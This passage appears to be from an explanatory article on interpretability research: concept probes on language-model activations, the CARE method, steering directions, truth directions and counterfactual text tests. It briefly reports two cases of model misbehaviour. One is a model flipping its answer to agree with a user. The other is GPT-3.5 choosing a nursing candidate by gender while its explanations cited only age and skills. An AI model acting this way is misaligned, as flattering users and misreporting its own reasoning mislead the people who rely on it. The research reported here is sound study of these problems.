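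1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.53

instead of 0.12. To correct the causal model, the analyst needs to know how common grey hair is among people of different ages in the new population, and the portraits alone won't tell her that if they come from another unrepresentative sample.

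## Concept directions in language models when the context changes

A concept can keep its meaning when the text around it changes. "The boys" is plural whether it stands alone or a long clause follows it, and an insult remains an insult whichever group it targets. A language model produces an activation for every token (a word or part of a word), and researchers often fit concept detectors to the activation at the last token. These detectors can fail on a new kind of text, as image detectors can on a new kind of picture.

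In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) give two reasons. The detector may have learned a spurious correlate of the concept. For example, if most plural subjects in the training texts had a relative clause, a detector for plural subjects may have learned to detect relative clauses. Or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts, in which case no single direction captures all of it.

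Suppose a layer's activation has two entries. In simple sentences, plural subjects have the activation (1, 1) and singular subjects have (−1, −1). In sentences with a relative clause, plural subjects have (1, −1) and singular subjects have (−1, 1). The first entry separates plural from singular in the same way in both kinds of sentence. The second also separates them within each kind, but its sign flips between the two, so a single detector for both kinds of sentence can't rely on it.

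### A shared direction and a remainder for each context

Their method, CARE, fits one shared direction *w* for all contexts and one remainder *r* for each context, at right angles to *w*. Both have length one. The combined reading for an activation *z* is

*w* · *z* + *r* · *z* + *b*

In the example, *w* is (1, 0), and the remainder *r* is (0, 1) for simple sentences and (0, −1) for sentences with a relative clause. With *b* set to 0, a plural subject in a simple sentence has a reading of 1 + 1 = 2. With the remainder for sentences with a relative clause, the reading would be 1 − 1 = 0, which would no longer show whether the subject is plural.

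Training minimises a joint loss, which is the cross-entropy of the combined reading, averaged with equal weight on each context. An optional second loss trains each remainder to predict the concept by itself, which keeps the remainder from becoming useless.

The analyst can also add a penalty that favours a shared direction that works equally well in every context. Karlekar and colleagues adapted three such penalties from research on distribution shift:

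- **V-REx** penalises the variance of the shared direction's loss across contexts.
- **GroupDRO** inspired a penalty on the gap between the worst context's loss and the average. With losses of 0.2 and 0.6, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- **IRM** penalises a detector if making all its readings larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some context.

After training, an analyst uses the shared direction alone if she doesn't know a text's context. If she does, she can add the remainder for that context.

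### Singular, plural and the relative clause

The grammatical-number test uses phrases such as "The grandfather" and "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. In the test phrases, this link between number and phrase type was the same, absent or reversed.

Karlekar and colleagues measured accuracy and an intervention score. To intervene, they took a paired phrase with the opposite grammatical number and copied its value along the concept direction into the original phrase's activations. They then divided the probability of the originally correct verb form by that of the wrong one, for example "is" by "are" after "The boy". The score is the geometric mean of these ratios. Lower is better, and a score below 1 means that the edit on average made the wrong form more likely than the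 originally correct one. The table shows the results for layer 10 of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Direction | Accuracy, same link | Accuracy, no link | Accuracy, reversed | Intervention score, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 93% | 50% | 6% | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 57% | 19% | 27.8 |
| Single direction with V-REx | 94% | 59% | 22% | 27.6 |
| Single direction with GroupDRO | 93% | 53% | 13% | 28.2 |
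| CARE, shared | 99% | 91% | 85% | 11.2 |
| CARE, shared plus remainder | 100% | 92% | 86% | 3.7 |

A detector that responded only to relative clauses would score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The difference of averages scores very close to this, so as a detector it captures almost nothing about number.

The penalties hardly help a single direction because they penalize differences between contexts, and the relative-clause detector is a shortcut that works equally well in both. It is right on 95% of simple phrases, because 95% of them are singular, and it is also right on 95% of the others. Its loss is the same in both contexts, so the V-REx and GroupDRO penalties are zero. The IRM penalty is also zero if the detector's confidence matches its accuracy.

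The failures are concentrated in two rare combinations, plurals in simple phrases and singulars with a relative clause. Zhao notes that GroupDRO protects only the groups it is given, and here it was given the two phrase types rather than the four combinations. An analyst with labels for both number and phrase type could weight the four combinations equally, which would remove the link between the two from the training data. The baselines did not include this remedy, and it might not work well either, because it would rely on about 30 phrases out of 600.

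### When knowing the context hurts

Adding the remainder did not lower accuracy in GPT-2, but it did in two newer models. Under the reversed link, adding the correct remainder to the shared direction lowered accuracy from 69% to 13% in Gemma-2B and from 79% to 6% in Ministral-3B.

Since 95% of simple training phrases were singular, a remainder can reduce its loss by pushing every simple phrase towards "singular", regardless of the subject. The combined detector then classifies by phrase type. Ministral's accuracies of 93%, 50% and 6% are what we would expect from such a detector.

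Validation could not reveal this problem, because the validation phrases had the same link as the training phrases. On Gemma, the two modes scored 94% and 93% when the link was unchanged, so an analyst would have had little reason to prefer the one that stayed accurate when the link was reversed. The headline result is that one of CARE's two modes was significantly more accurate than every other method in 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test mix, but an analyst has to choose the mode before seeing the shifted data.

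A test with faulty context labels raises the question of how much CARE's accuracy depends on those labels. Karlekar and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels at random and retrained CARE. When half are flipped, the labels contain no information about the context. Yet under the reversed link, the shared direction was still 88% accurate in GPT-2 (84% with correct labels) and 75% accurate in Ministral (78% with correct labels).

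The researchers see this as a sign of robustness. It also means CARE's large advantage over logistic regression in this test can't come mainly from knowing the contexts. Something else in the fitting must matter, perhaps the fixed length of the vectors. The settings chosen for GPT-2's layer 11 are also puzzling. They give the joint loss a weight of zero, so no loss directly trained the shared direction to detect number, yet it was still 83% accurate under reversal.

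### The worst detector makes the best edit

The difference of averages classified only 6% of the phrases correctly under reversal, but it had the best intervention score in the table and was the only direction there that made the wrong verb form more likely on average. The vector contains everything that separated plural from singular training phrases, including number. The relative clause mostly determines how the vector classifies a phrase, but the part that represents number may be enough to switch the verb. Karlekar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

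The same thing happened with toxicity. In GPT-2's layer 11, the difference of averages distinguished toxic from harmless statements with only 54% accuracy on an even mix of target groups. Pushing activations along this direction raised the share of continuations that another language model judged toxic from 17.5% to 94.6%, while pushing them along CARE's combined directions raised it to 52.2%. Across all 30 comparisons, CARE had the best intervention score in 19 and the difference of averages in the other 11.

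These comparisons use the same edit or the same strength for every method, but one direction may disturb the model more than another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by measuring how much each edit changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences and comparing directions at the same level of disturbance. They also used larger models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

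The directions tested ranged from one adjusted to separate the two classes well to the plain difference of averages. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors were near the direction adjusted for separation, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for changing the output were closer to the difference of averages.

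Using the wrong direction weakened the effect more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the best detector's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages. For sentiment, it had about the same effect, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more. That gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for fitting and intervention.

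Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A vector that will be added to activations is mapped from the old model to the new one. A detector needs the reverse map, which converts the new model's activations into inputs for the old detector. The transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the new model's own detectors, while the transferred differences of averages had 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own. These figures overstate the detectors' advantage, because AUC changes little near its maximum of 1, even when detectors differ in how well they separate the classes. On a scale without this ceiling, the transferred detectors kept 65% to 79%.

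### Groups that the detector has not seen

The toxicity experiment uses ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about demographic groups. The detectors were trained on 356 statements about eight groups, with 65% of the statements about LGBTQ people. Karlekar and colleagues then tested the detectors on statements about five groups absent from training: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities.

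A new group has no remainder, which leaves only the shared direction. This direction had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer, and was best in 11 of the 15 individual comparisons. However, several of the new groups resemble old ones. The training data included statements about Mexican and Middle Eastern people and about people with physical disabilities, so a detector could do well on Latino and Muslim targets without detecting toxicity in general.

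The shared direction was the best method, but it was still not reliable. On an even mix of the familiar groups, it was 62% and 70% accurate at the two GPT-2 layers and 83% accurate in Ministral. Results for a third concept, harmful requests, were broadly similar.

### Swapping the remainders

The researchers tested whether the remainders contain part of the concept by giving each example another context's remainder and measuring how much accuracy fell. They call this drop the swap cost. In the two-entry example, the swap makes every reading 0, so the detector does no better than chance.

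The researchers tested the measure on partly artificial data. They used real GPT-2 activations as background noise and added a concept whose structure they had chosen. They trained the detectors with a strong link between context and label, then reversed that link. The table shows accuracy with the correct remainder, where CARE used the GroupDRO penalty.

| How the concept is encoded | Logistic regression | CARE | Cost of swapping |
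|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction only | 99.7% | 99.5% | Near zero |
| Shared and context-specific parts | 100% | 100% | Modest |
| Context-specific part opposes the shared one | 95.8% | 99.6% | Large |
| Different direction in each context | 54.2% without remainders (GroupDRO) | 95.2% | Large |

The swap cost followed the true structure, so analysts who have labelled texts from each context can use it as a diagnostic. CARE's advantage was largest when the contexts had conflicting directions. Ordinary logistic regression also failed there, scoring 54.1%. A simpler method that first fits a shared direction and then adds remainders scored 92.8%, so most of the gain came from having remainders at all.

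In the first row, logistic regression remained almost perfect on the artificial data even when the misleading link between context and label was reversed. With real phrases, it fell to 19%. The artificial data therefore doesn't reproduce the failure that CARE was meant to fix.

In all these experiments, someone has to name the relevant contexts in advance. A developer who separates texts by target group won't notice that a detector depends on text length. The experiments also covered only three concepts and models of up to seven billion parameters, and each detector used a single layer.

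### A failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and more varied contexts. They fitted detectors for true and false statements of five kinds, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and events in novels. A detector fitted on one kind usually worked on the others. But it failed almost completely (AUC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

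A detector fitted on all the kinds of falsehood together worked well on all of them, so there was a shared direction that fitting on narrower data had missed. One failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the model represents a kind of falsehood separately, or that a developer needs a separate detector for every context.

The researchers also found a better way to compare two detectors than the ordinary cosine similarity. For detectors *v* and *u*, they calculate

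(*v* · Σ*u*) / √((*v* · Σ*v*) × (*u* · Σ*u*))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. This is the correlation between the two detectors' readings on those texts. Suppose *v* = (1, 5) and *u* = (1, −5), and the two entries vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The ordinary cosine similarity is −0.92, so the vectors seem almost opposite. Their readings have a correlation of 0.995, because the entry on which they disagree hardly ever changes.

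Across pairs of datasets, this correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well detectors transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The nearly perpendicular *sofa* vectors from ADE20k and Pascal may therefore work more similarly as detectors than their angle suggests. The comparison requires a detector fitted on the target data, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. It also doesn't measure whether adding one vector would have the same effect as adding the other.

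As with CARE, the best direction for detection was not the best for changing the output. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly lowered it.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that simply telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct changed how well truth detectors generalised. The best layer also depended on the task, with truth directions appearing in earlier layers for facts than for reasoning.

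### Changing the text itself

An edited activation may not match any real text, so a more direct test is to change the concept in the text and run the model again. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. The model chose the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its written explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

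Changing one concept should often change others too. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use a causal model to specify these influences, such as how a job applicant's gender affects education and experience. GPT-4o writes a personal statement from the concepts this model produces, along with background details and a template. To make the counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, update those it influences, and have GPT-4o write a new statement with the same background details and template. The concept's effect is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two statements.

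They did the same for medical forum posts and for interviews with nurses about workplace violence. An explanation method then has to estimate the effects without seeing the counterfactual texts. One score, the error distance, measures how far its estimates are from the true effects, so 0 is perfect. The other, order-faithfulness, measures how often it puts two effects in the right order. For example, if changing education has a larger effect than changing age, the method should rank education higher. A perfect order-faithfulness score is 1, and a random ranking would score about 0.5.

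| Explanation method | Error distance | Order, single texts | Order, overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned network | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching, predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Texts edited by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Erasing the concept from activations | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Concept vectors | – | – | 0.41 |

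Matching compares the model's outputs on the original text and on an existing text that has the new concept value but is otherwise similar. The best version measures similarity with a network trained on the same prediction task. It worked especially well for an explained model of the same type, with an error distance of 0.16, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. Matching needs a pool of similar texts with known concepts, which an analyst may not have in a new domain.

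Toker and colleagues count the indirect effects that their causal model specifies, and an editor who doesn't know that model can't reproduce them reliably. Matton and colleagues instead asked what happens when only gender changes, so the low score for edited texts doesn't invalidate the nursing example.

Concept vectors of the kind Kim and colleagues introduced, combined with a method that divides the credit for a prediction among concepts, ranked the concepts no better than chance. The test covered only three fairly small models, and it measured the general importance of each concept rather than corrections of individual mistakes, so it did not directly test CCE. But researchers could use the same procedure to test CCE in text, by rewriting a text to reflect a proposed change of concept and checking whether this corrects the model's answer.
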